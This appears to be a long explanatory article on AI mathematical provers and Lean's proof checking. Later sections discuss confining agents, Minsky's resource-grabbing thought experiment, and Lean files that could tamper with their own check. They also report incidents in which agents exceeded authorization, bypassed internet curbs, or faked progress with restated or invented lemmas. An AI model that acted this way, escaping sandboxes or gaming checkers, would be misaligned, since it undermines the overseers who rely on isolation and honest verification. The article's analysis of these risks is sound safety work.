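| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
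| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Raising the budget from two minutes to 500 days multiplies the computation by 360,000 but does not quite double the olympiad score. The gains also vary by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the algebra and number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

### Choosing a tactic, and nothing else

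During a search, AlphaProof can only output a tactic as text for Lean to run on the current goal. It cannot choose the theorem, decide whether to prove or refute it, extend its time limit, look up a paper or send a message. The scheduler and the generator of variants are separate programs in a pipeline that people set up beforehand. More computing power would help AlphaProof, as the table shows, but none of its actions can get it more. Bostrom's imaginary agent, by contrast, could turn the solar system into computers because its actions could affect the solar system.

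This confinement is about as strict as possible. Anything unforeseen in the search has to be an unforeseen tactic, and people can read every tactic that contributes to the result in the proof. Some are very odd. Halfway through a proof about an integral from the 2016 Putnam, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, AlphaProof adds a harmless step that no mathematician would write. It splits the proof into two cases, according to whether any real numbers exist, then closes the case where none exist with a single tactic and continues.

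Restricting the search to tactics is not quite enough to keep it inside Lean. A tactic is a small program, and one of Lean's tactics, `run_tac`, runs whatever code follows it. The search therefore stays inside Lean only if the surrounding software blocks or contains such code. Hubert and colleagues describe a time limit on each tactic and a cap on the size of numbers, but these safeguards are meant to stop computations from using up the machine's resources, which can happen even with an ordinary tactic.

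To let the search work on one subgoal at a time, the environment temporarily marks the others as done, using an axiom called `internalSorry` that closes any goal. A tactic that used this axiom could appear to prove anything. The developers hid the axiom to discourage its use. They also ran every finished proof through ordinary Lean again and checked that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

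### Four problems out of six

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and in 2024 contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve them. Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof's training and settings before the problems came out. It asked Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, to mark the solutions by the official rules.

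Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, though their attempts at one of the two combinatorics problems failed throughout the first day. The markers had advised that being able to solve the problems mattered more than being able to translate them, and contestants also receive the problems in their own languages. In a side experiment, the automatic translator got three of the five right, the same three that AlphaProof later solved. Mathlib lacked much of the geometry used in olympiads, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem.

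Several problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean theorem has to contain the answer. This caused some suspicion at first. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, a reader pointed out that the formal version of problem 6 already included the number 2, which solvers were supposed to find. Hubert and colleagues later explained that Gemini had produced 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and AlphaProof had spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

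AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of training on variants of each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. All four solutions got full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the gold-medal threshold as 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

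The comparison with a silver medallist is fair for the score but not for the time taken. Gowers, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that human competitors given as much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He added that the result was still well beyond what automatic provers could do before.

### What was surprising about problem 6

Only five contestants solved problem 6. It concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

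*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

The question is how many different values *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take as *r* varies. The answer is 2, though 1 is a reasonable first guess because the sum is always 0 for the obvious example, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Proving the answer requires an example with two values and an argument that there are never three.

The function *f*(*x*) = 2⌈*x*⌉ − *x* works, where ⌈*x*⌉ is *x* rounded up to an integer. It reflects *x* across ⌈*x*⌉, so 0.7 goes to 1.3. If *x* is *s* below ⌈*x*⌉ and *y* is *t* below ⌈*y*⌉, a short calculation shows that the first equation holds whenever *t* ≤ *s* and the second whenever *s* ≤ *t*, so at least one always holds. The sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is 0 if *r* is an integer and 2 if it is not.

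Gowers called it very impressive that a program could come up with "a non-obvious construction like this", and said it was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Google DeepMind's announcement does not specify which solution he meant. Problem 6 fits his description, but so does the geometry problem, where AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that the problem does not mention, creating the similar triangles the proof needs.

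In either case, he was surprised by the program. The contestants' results show that the mathematics was hard to find, and the construction was unexpected from a machine. But the people who set the problem already knew the answer, and Chen (2024) had a collection of human solutions, *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, ready the day after Google DeepMind's announcement. So the answer was novel only in the weak sense that hardly anyone had foreseen that a program would produce it.

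A proof can also look strange without containing a strange idea. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. The first applies the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, which bounds *P* by *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The usual human solution begins the same way. The second passes the rest to `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities, with the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a* as hints. The proof doesn't explain why those cubes help. The proofs that Google DeepMind published in 2024 contain explanatory comments, but Lean experts added them after AlphaProof produced the proofs, as one of its developers told the Lean community (2024).

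### From olympiad problems to open ones

Other developers soon caught up. At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, and Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, each solved five of the six problems, although ByteDance needed extra time for its fifth. ByteDance solved the geometry problem outside Lean, using a separate engine called Seed-Geometry, which it had built because Lean lacked support for geometry. Aristotle also has a separate geometry solver, alongside a system that combines a search in Lean with a language model that first plans the proof as a series of lemmas in ordinary language. That December, another start-up, Axiom, tried its AxiomProver on the new Putnam problems and reported Lean proofs of all twelve, some of them completed after the students' time limit.

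Aristotle has since moved on to research problems, sometimes with help. For Erdős problem 728, on when one product of factorials divides another, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the informal argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives a readable account of that proof, with a table matching twelve lemmas to parts of the Lean file. Aristotle did less well with whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that Aristotle failed on two papers about Erdős problems after tens of hours, while the rival system formalized all seven target theorems in them.

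Google DeepMind itself ran the largest of these tests on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system that includes AlphaProof but relies mainly on a Gemini model. The model edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and an unfinished proof, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. It can mark gaps with `sorry` and call AlphaProof to fill them.

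Lean either accepts or rejects a finished proof, but a search also needs a way to tell which unfinished proofs are worth pursuing. AlphaProof uses its network's estimates. AlphaProof Nexus has other language models compare seven drafts at a time, then converts the results into chess-style ratings. Drafts with high ratings, and some it has neglected, become starting points for the next round.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in Lean. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting what they spent on the other 344. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970. In the failed attempts, the best drafts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on supposedly well-known results that did not exist. Instructing the system not to restate the theorem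 this way did not stop it, but a proof with a gap does not count, so neither problem led to a false success.

They also report that the system solved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. After a manual review, the team considered these 44 correctly formalized and previously unproved. However, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, notes that the public repository contains only 38 of the proofs. Gemini had selected the conjectures and was instructed to leave out famous ones. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no reference or link for the sequence, so perhaps nobody had tried hard to prove them. Three months later, Adamczewski reported that a general-purpose language model with a few simple tools had solved 147 of the 492.

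### Whether recombination is original

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still object that the systems only recombine known techniques. The techniques that Tsoukalas and colleagues list for their nine problems support this objection. They include the Chinese remainder theorem, a greedy colouring, and sequences that grow fast enough that their terms don't interfere with one another, all of which are standard.

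Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, shows what recombination can do. Let *A* be the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose digits in base 4 are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number in *A* and a number in *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets. A rough count suggests that they could. Up to *N* there are about *N*^0.63 numbers in *A* and *N*^0.5 in *B*, so there are about *N*^1.13 pairs, more than enough to reach every number.

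The answer is nevertheless no. The largest number below a power of 3 that has only 0s and 1s in base 3 is about half that power, so *A* has a gap from there up to the power. Similarly, *B* has a gap from about a third of each power of 4 up to that power. Some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. If both powers are about *S*, the members of *A* below its gap are at most about *S*/2 and those of *B* at most about *S*/3. Their sums are therefore at most about 5*S*/6, and no other sums appear until about *S*, which removes a sixth of the range. The proof uses induction to remove more of the range in this way, until the share that remains is as small as one likes.

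Each step is elementary, and a number theorist could follow it at a blackboard, but nobody had put the steps together in thirty years. Mathematicians had tried to answer the 1970 question, publishing papers on it in 2001, 2004 and 2016. The proofs are the kind of success one would expect from Bloom's remark about depth and breadth.

The objection that these systems only recombine known results would also apply to every human proof in Lean, since all Lean proofs combine axioms and earlier theorems. A more useful question is whether a system produces anything people can use beyond the theorem itself, and there is at least one good example. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave AlphaProof Nexus an open question about an optimization method and let it vary the method's step sizes as well as the proof. Earlier work had approximated the method by a continuous motion. The system worked with the separate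 steps directly and found new step sizes with a better guarantee. Other researchers have already extended the result.

An unfamiliar style is not evidence that a proof is original. In a discussion among the Lean community (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described AI-written Lean as "very unidiomatic" and five to ten times as long as an expert's. Mirek Olšák replied that the same is true of Lean proofs by non-experts.

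The sceptic has a stronger case about new concepts. Hubert and colleagues concede that olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of ideas, while research also requires building theories that add to it. AlphaProof's tactics can introduce an object or an intermediate claim within one proof, but they can't add a definition to the library for later proofs to use. AlphaProof Nexus can write its own definitions and lemmas, but Tsoukalas and colleagues say that it still can't solve most Erdős problems, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory".

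That extra freedom may partly explain why it got further. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine solved Erdős problems. A simple loop of Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof or the ratings, solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freedom, because AlphaProof ran without training on variants, and the same loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none. The successful system wrote whole Lean files, which are programs and could contain malicious code, so Google DeepMind compiled them in isolated containers. It also checked after every session that the model had not altered the theorem.

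## When general-purpose agents do the proving

AlphaProof's search stayed inside Lean because it could only choose tactics. Since 2025 the strongest results have mostly come from general-purpose language models, which reason in ordinary mathematical prose, write and run programs, and often produce Lean only at the end.

Google DeepMind took a step in this direction at the 2025 olympiad by giving the problems to Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, which solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum explained that such a model can be faster because it can cite a theorem that Lean's library lacks, as a mathematician would, whereas AlphaProof has to prove it from scratch.

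At first, people often used one model to find a proof and another to formalize it. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a December 2025 paper by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt, for which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the proofs and Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the Lean code. By August 2026 a single model could do both jobs. That month Anthropic announced that its model Claude had raised a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about, from 41.6% to 67.2%, and had also written a formal proof.

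Lean's kernel still checks proofs the same way, but an agent searching for a proof can now do most of what a programmer could do at a computer.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is the best-documented example of such a search, although most of the details come from the company. The run produced the proof that a smooth force can make a fluid blow up. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new internal model for only a few days and decided to try it on every prize problem still open, along with some easier ones.

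The model ran as many agents. An agent is a running copy of a model that can take actions, such as opening a file or starting a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. These agents could read a stored copy of the web, run code and send messages to other agents in their group. The group that eventually succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up that needs no external force. This result surprised OpenAI's staff and convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

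The staff kept intervening after that. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had this help. People also took part in the search for the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, though he wrote that Claude far surpassed him near the end.

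The Navier–Stokes agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Reading all the messages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than twenty working years. At a generous estimate of 2,000 tokens a page, the 166-page proof makes up about one in every 400,000 tokens they produced.

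OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, estimated several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, a figure given at the company's news conference.

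The higher figure may cover more than Navier–Stokes. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems together, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate better. The internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. By any of these figures, OpenAI spent more than the $1 million prize.

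### What the agents could do that AlphaProof could not

| During the search | AlphaProof | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What they write | One tactic at a time | Prose, programs and messages |
| What they can read | The current proof state | A stored copy of the web and other agents' messages |
| What they can run | Tactics in Lean | Programs of their own |
| When Lean checks the work | After every tactic | After the agents have finished the proof |

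All of this is useful in mathematics. A program can test an idea on examples before anyone tries to prove it, an old paper may contain the right technique, and messages let thousands of agents divide up the work. But a program can do anything its machine permits. For AlphaProof's developers, a tactic that ran arbitrary code was a gap to close, whereas OpenAI's agents could run code because they needed to.

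There are two separate ways to restrict a system that proves theorems. One is to limit its output by accepting only a valid proof of the chosen statement, which Lean does regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The other is to limit its search by controlling what it can read, run and contact while it works. Lean did much of both for AlphaProof, because the system's moves were tactics and its result was a proof made of tactics. With general-purpose agents, Lean still limits the output, but whoever sets up the machines and the network has to limit the search.

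The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof shows how little one can learn from a proof about how it was found. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University already had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and they were the source of the rumour that OpenAI's staff had heard. Buckmaster had been putting drafts of this work into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the new model on them, and said in a public statement reported by Live Science that he had received no answer.

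OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products helped improve its models. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports Bubeck's denial that the work had any influence, but also writes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Rerunning the Lean file cannot help settle whether their work influenced the proof, because the proof would pass either way.

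### The machine that had to settle the Riemann hypothesis

Long before AI systems could prove difficult theorems, people argued that a purely mathematical goal would not keep a powerful machine's actions harmless. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who suggested that a machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, attributes the idea "possibly" to Minsky. Its version, like Nick Bostrom's, involves the whole solar system, and humanity dies in the process.

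The example works because the goal is so innocent. A proof about prime numbers harms nobody, and the machine has nothing against people. The argument needs four premises:

1. The machine has a lasting goal of settling the hypothesis, and it chooses whatever actions best serve that goal.
2. More computing power makes success more likely.
3. Nothing in the goal counts against taking that power from people.
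4. The machine is able to take it, and nobody can stop it.

If all four are true, the machine takes the resources. None of them depends on what a proof looks like, so a stricter check on proofs would not block the conclusion. They also depend little on mathematics. A machine whose goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach as reliably as possible might also seek more computers. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

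In Minsky's story, the machine does the damage while it is still searching for a proof. Lean would give it a clear point at which to stop, since the task is finished once Lean accepts a proof, but that point would come too late to prevent the damage. If the hypothesis were impossible to prove or refute, the machine would never reach it.

### How much of the argument applies to today's systems

The premise about computing power has the most direct support of the four. AlphaProof solved more problems with a larger budget, and OpenAI put more agents on Navier–Stokes once the problem looked promising. Resources therefore went to a famous mathematical problem, much as in the thought experiment, except that people decided to move them. An agent could in principle attract resources in the same way by overstating its partial results, since Lean checks proofs but not progress reports. Nothing in OpenAI's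 account suggests that this happened.

The premise about a lasting goal is much more doubtful. Developers typically reward a model in training for each problem separately. Each problem starts with a new budget, and keeping machines from the last one would not increase the model's reward. This training gives the model a reason to get the current answer accepted, but no direct reason to gather power for years to come, so for now a prover trained this way is a poor match for Minsky's machine. The training could still produce longer-lasting goals by accident, and the case for expecting short-term behaviour gets weaker as developers train models on longer tasks.

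A fixed budget restricts an agent only if the agent cannot change it, and an agent that can run code might get around a limit set in software. Even an agent with no lasting goal can benefit from more computing power or an unauthorized shortcut when solving the problem at hand. So a narrower version of the argument still holds, in which the agent tries only to finish its current task and takes only what it can reach from its own computer.

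The third premise, that nothing counts against taking resources from people, would hold for an agent trained only on whether its answers pass. Developers also train general models to follow instructions, which should count against exceeding set limits, but the effect of this training can weaken in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company's models had become worse at retaining instructions over long stretches of work, and that further training had improved this.

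Evidence from 2026 supports the narrower version of the argument. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. But it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture took unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI paused access to it while it built better safeguards. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarized an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, where agents had far exceeded their authorization to get credit for tasks they had not solved.

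No report of a similar incident during mathematical work has turned up. This is mildly reassuring, but companies decide what to publish, and in its July account OpenAI did not state the subject of one of the two tasks. OpenAI mentions monitoring and isolation in its description of the Navier–Stokes run, but not whether the monitors flagged anything.

One reason to expect fewer incidents in research mathematics than on benchmarks is that a benchmark problem has a known answer stored somewhere, which an agent can gain by finding. Nobody had a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up for the agents to take. But an open problem can have valuable partial answers in someone's private files, as Buckmaster's drafts show, and agents can use any amount of computing power on it.

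### What comes from mathematics and what from the set-up

Agents that search for mathematical proofs are practical to confine. A proof does not require experiments, purchases or conversations with strangers, so an agent can look for one without changing anything outside its own machine. A theorem proved in 1934 is still true, so an agent loses little by reading a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. It can run its programs on an isolated machine and send messages only to other agents working on the same problem. OpenAI's agents had wide freedom to choose their approach, and the company says they found the proof under restrictions like these.

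But these restrictions are no stronger when the agents are doing mathematics. The isolation has to work, the budget has to be out of the agents' control, and someone has to notice if an agent gets past either. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet restrictions on September 20, two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post, and, like the Navier–Stokes agents, it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

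## How Lean's kernel checks a proof, and how far the verdict can be trusted

When agents run their own programs and exchange millions of messages during a search, nobody can follow everything they do, so people rely on the check at the end. The largest test of that check so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Lean's developers and users certified the proof a day later, although nobody understood it yet. Whether they were right depends on how the kernel checks a proof and what it accepts without checking.

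### From source file to accepted theorem

Lean first turns what the author wrote into a complete term in its core language. This stage is called *elaboration*, and it accounts for much of Lean's code. In the evenness proof from the first section, the author wrote `s + t` without specifying which kind of addition it was. The elaborator works out that *s* and *t* are integers and produces

```
@HAdd.hAdd ℤ ℤ ℤ instHAdd s t
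```

which spells out the types of both inputs and the result, and where to find the definition of addition. The elaborator also runs the tactics. A single word such as `ring` can produce a long term that records which laws of algebra to apply and where.

The kernel receives the finished term and the type it is supposed to have. It compares the two by a short list of rules. Take the theorem `p → q → p` and its proof `fun hp => fun hq => hp`:

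1. The term is a function, and the type is an arrow from *p* to `q → p`. The kernel assumes an input `hp` of type *p* and has to confirm that the rest of the term has type `q → p`.
2. The rest is another function, so the kernel assumes an input `hq` of type *q* and has to confirm that what remains has type *p*.
3. What remains is `hp`, which has type *p* by the assumption in step 1. The kernel accepts the proof.

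Another rule covers the use of earlier results. If *f* has type `A → B` and *a* has type `A`, then *f* applied to *a* has type `B`. Citing a theorem means applying a function in this way, and long proofs contain a huge number of these applications.

The kernel also has to check whether two different expressions are equal by definition, which it does by calculating. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it unfolds the definition of addition until both sides are identical. This is the most complicated part of checking a proof, because some calculations are very long and the kernel needs shortcuts to finish them.

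Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. The theorem above uses none, and most of Mathlib relies on at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one makes related objects equal when a mathematician decides to treat them as the same, and the axiom of choice provides an object of a given type whenever there is a proof that one exists. If a proof depends on a `sorry`, the list includes an extra axiom, even if the `sorry` is in a lemma thousands of files away.

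### Why a small program can check a huge proof

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is a solution takes one multiplication. Proofs are also easier to check than to find, because a finished term contains every step and the kernel never has to search for the next one. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began building an early proof checker in the 1960s, is a design rule based on this difference: a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. The programs that find the proofs then don't have to be small or reliable.

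MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* describes an independent checker for Lean, written in Rust, with a core of just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. The Riemann proof is more than 3,000 times as long. A person can read through 5,000 lines of code for mistakes in a few days.

Human referees can't always be certain that a very long proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain that the proof was correct. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from 2003 to 2014. Most of that effort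 went into writing the formal proof, a job that AI systems can now do.

The kernel's inputs are a term, a type and the definitions and theorems they refer to. They don't include the author's name or employer. This was useful in November 2026, because Anthropic made its stock market debut in the same week as the Riemann announcement and had an obvious interest in good news about Claude. A referee might have wondered about that interest, but it did not affect whether the term had the right type.

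### What people still have to trust

The kernel's verdict can be trusted only if the logic it implements is consistent, because every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which therefore contained itself, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Lean avoids this problem by arranging its types in levels so that none contains itself. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of ordinary set theory is. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

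The kernel's code can also be wrong even if the logic is right. For years, the fast evaluator that Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, uses for long calculations could confuse the alternatives in a type with several hundred of them and treat different values as equal. Members of the Coq team discovered the bug and confirmed it by getting Coq to accept a proof of a false statement. In another case, from 2013, Coq's rule for recursive functions was slightly too permissive, and combined with the axiom that equivalent statements are equal, it led to a contradiction. That axiom is one of Lean's three standard axioms, but Lean's kernel has a simpler rule for recursion and doesn't need the check that failed in Coq.

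Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs too, and Xataka notes that its kernel has occasionally been wrong. These bugs rarely affect ordinary mathematics, because people hardly ever write the strange terms that trigger them. But an AI system that tries millions of terms and keeps whatever passes could hit a bug by accident, and the error would go unnoticed if nobody read the proof.

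The usual remedy for kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. A coding mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others, so a proof that passes them all probably doesn't exploit such a mistake. But this helps only with mistakes that people make independently. If Lean's logic itself had a flaw, every kernel that implemented the logic correctly would have the same flaw.

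People also have to trust the compiler that turns a kernel into machine code, and the machine that runs it. The tactic `native_decide` increases this dependence because it compiles and runs a calculation, then accepts the result without having the kernel repeat the work. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it uses `native_decide`, so reviewers can reject proofs that do. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, checked a release of ten results for `native_decide`, `sorry` and added axioms.

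The kernel also can't check whether definitions match their names. If someone redefined "prime" to mean "odd", the kernel would accept valid proofs about odd numbers as proofs about "prime" numbers. No improvement to the kernel can catch this, so someone has to read the definitions behind a statement or take them from a library that others have read.

### Why a Lean file is not inert

Because users can write their own tactics and other programs in Lean, opening a Lean file can run its author's code. One line is enough to show it:

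```
#eval IO.println "This file is running"
```

The message appears as soon as Lean processes this line. The author could instead have written a command to delete files or contact another computer. Such code could also interfere with the check. It runs in the same process as Lean and might tamper with Lean's record of which theorems have passed, or simply print a false message that the check succeeded.

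A file from an honest colleague rarely poses this problem. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted could in principle learn to write such code without any malicious intent, if the code made an invalid proof appear to pass. The system would then be using novel means, because it would be acting on the checker. So a Lean source file that nobody has isolated fails the third condition for confinement, that the output be inert.

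Exporting the proof restores the condition. After elaboration, a program writes out the finished terms, their types and everything they depend on as plain data, leaving out the tactics and other code. A separate checker then reads the data and type-checks all of it from the beginning. Hostile code that tampered with the export could only produce a different list of terms, which the checker would examine just as strictly. Asked whether people need to trust Lean's own checker, de Moura said they can export the proof and use external ones.

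Comparator, which Lean FRO launched in June 2026, combines these steps. Someone trustworthy first writes the target theorem in a challenge file of the kind Rute proposed, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports it. It then checks that the submitted theorem and the definitions behind it match the challenge, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the exported proof through a kernel. A reader who finds `sorry` in a published collection of proofs may therefore be looking at the challenge files, as noze was.

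The tool quickly became a standard. Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems uses it to judge submissions, which must be correct but need not be readable. Anthropic reported that the Lean version of its August result on the zeta function had passed the tool's check. Another project from 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, is a public benchmark for independent checkers. Such a benchmark needs invalid proofs as well as valid ones, because a checker that accepted everything would get a perfect score on valid proofs alone.

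### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

The Riemann zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but the function can be extended in a single natural way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are up to a given number, and the positions of these zeros determine how far the true count can differ from that estimate.

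Alpöge described the work in a four-page note on his website. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, it began in earnest on October 6, the day OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that excludes zeros from part of the region where they might lie. For weeks Alpöge and Claude tried to adapt existing methods. Combining several of these methods led to the breakthrough on November 15, and by the next day they had also proved a more general hypothesis.

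The starting point was a new method that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Proving this analogue comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution, and he used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, which limits the number of solutions.

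Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument does not carry over directly. Hindustan Times reports that in the new proof, a sequence of transformations replaces the derivatives that Stepanov used. Alpöge had that idea, and Claude determined how many transformations were needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. In a footnote, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

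Unusually for the author of a famous theorem, Alpöge could explain the plan but could not vouch for every step from his own understanding, and he referred anyone in doubt to the Lean code. He said he had released only the code because a written version would be unreadable. Many reports repeated his figure of 250,000 pages, but he has since apologized for it as a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because the release included no written argument, readers could not wrongly assume that Lean had checked one, as they could with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

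### How others checked it

On November 12, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them as whether the formal statement matches the problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run these checks on many of the results OpenAI had released in October. The Riemann proof underwent all four within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through his questions in order. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organization that supports the library, endorsed the statement.

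The formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it there. The American Institute of Mathematics had used it in a list of open problems in Lean, with `sorry` where the proof should go. It is short enough to read in full:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
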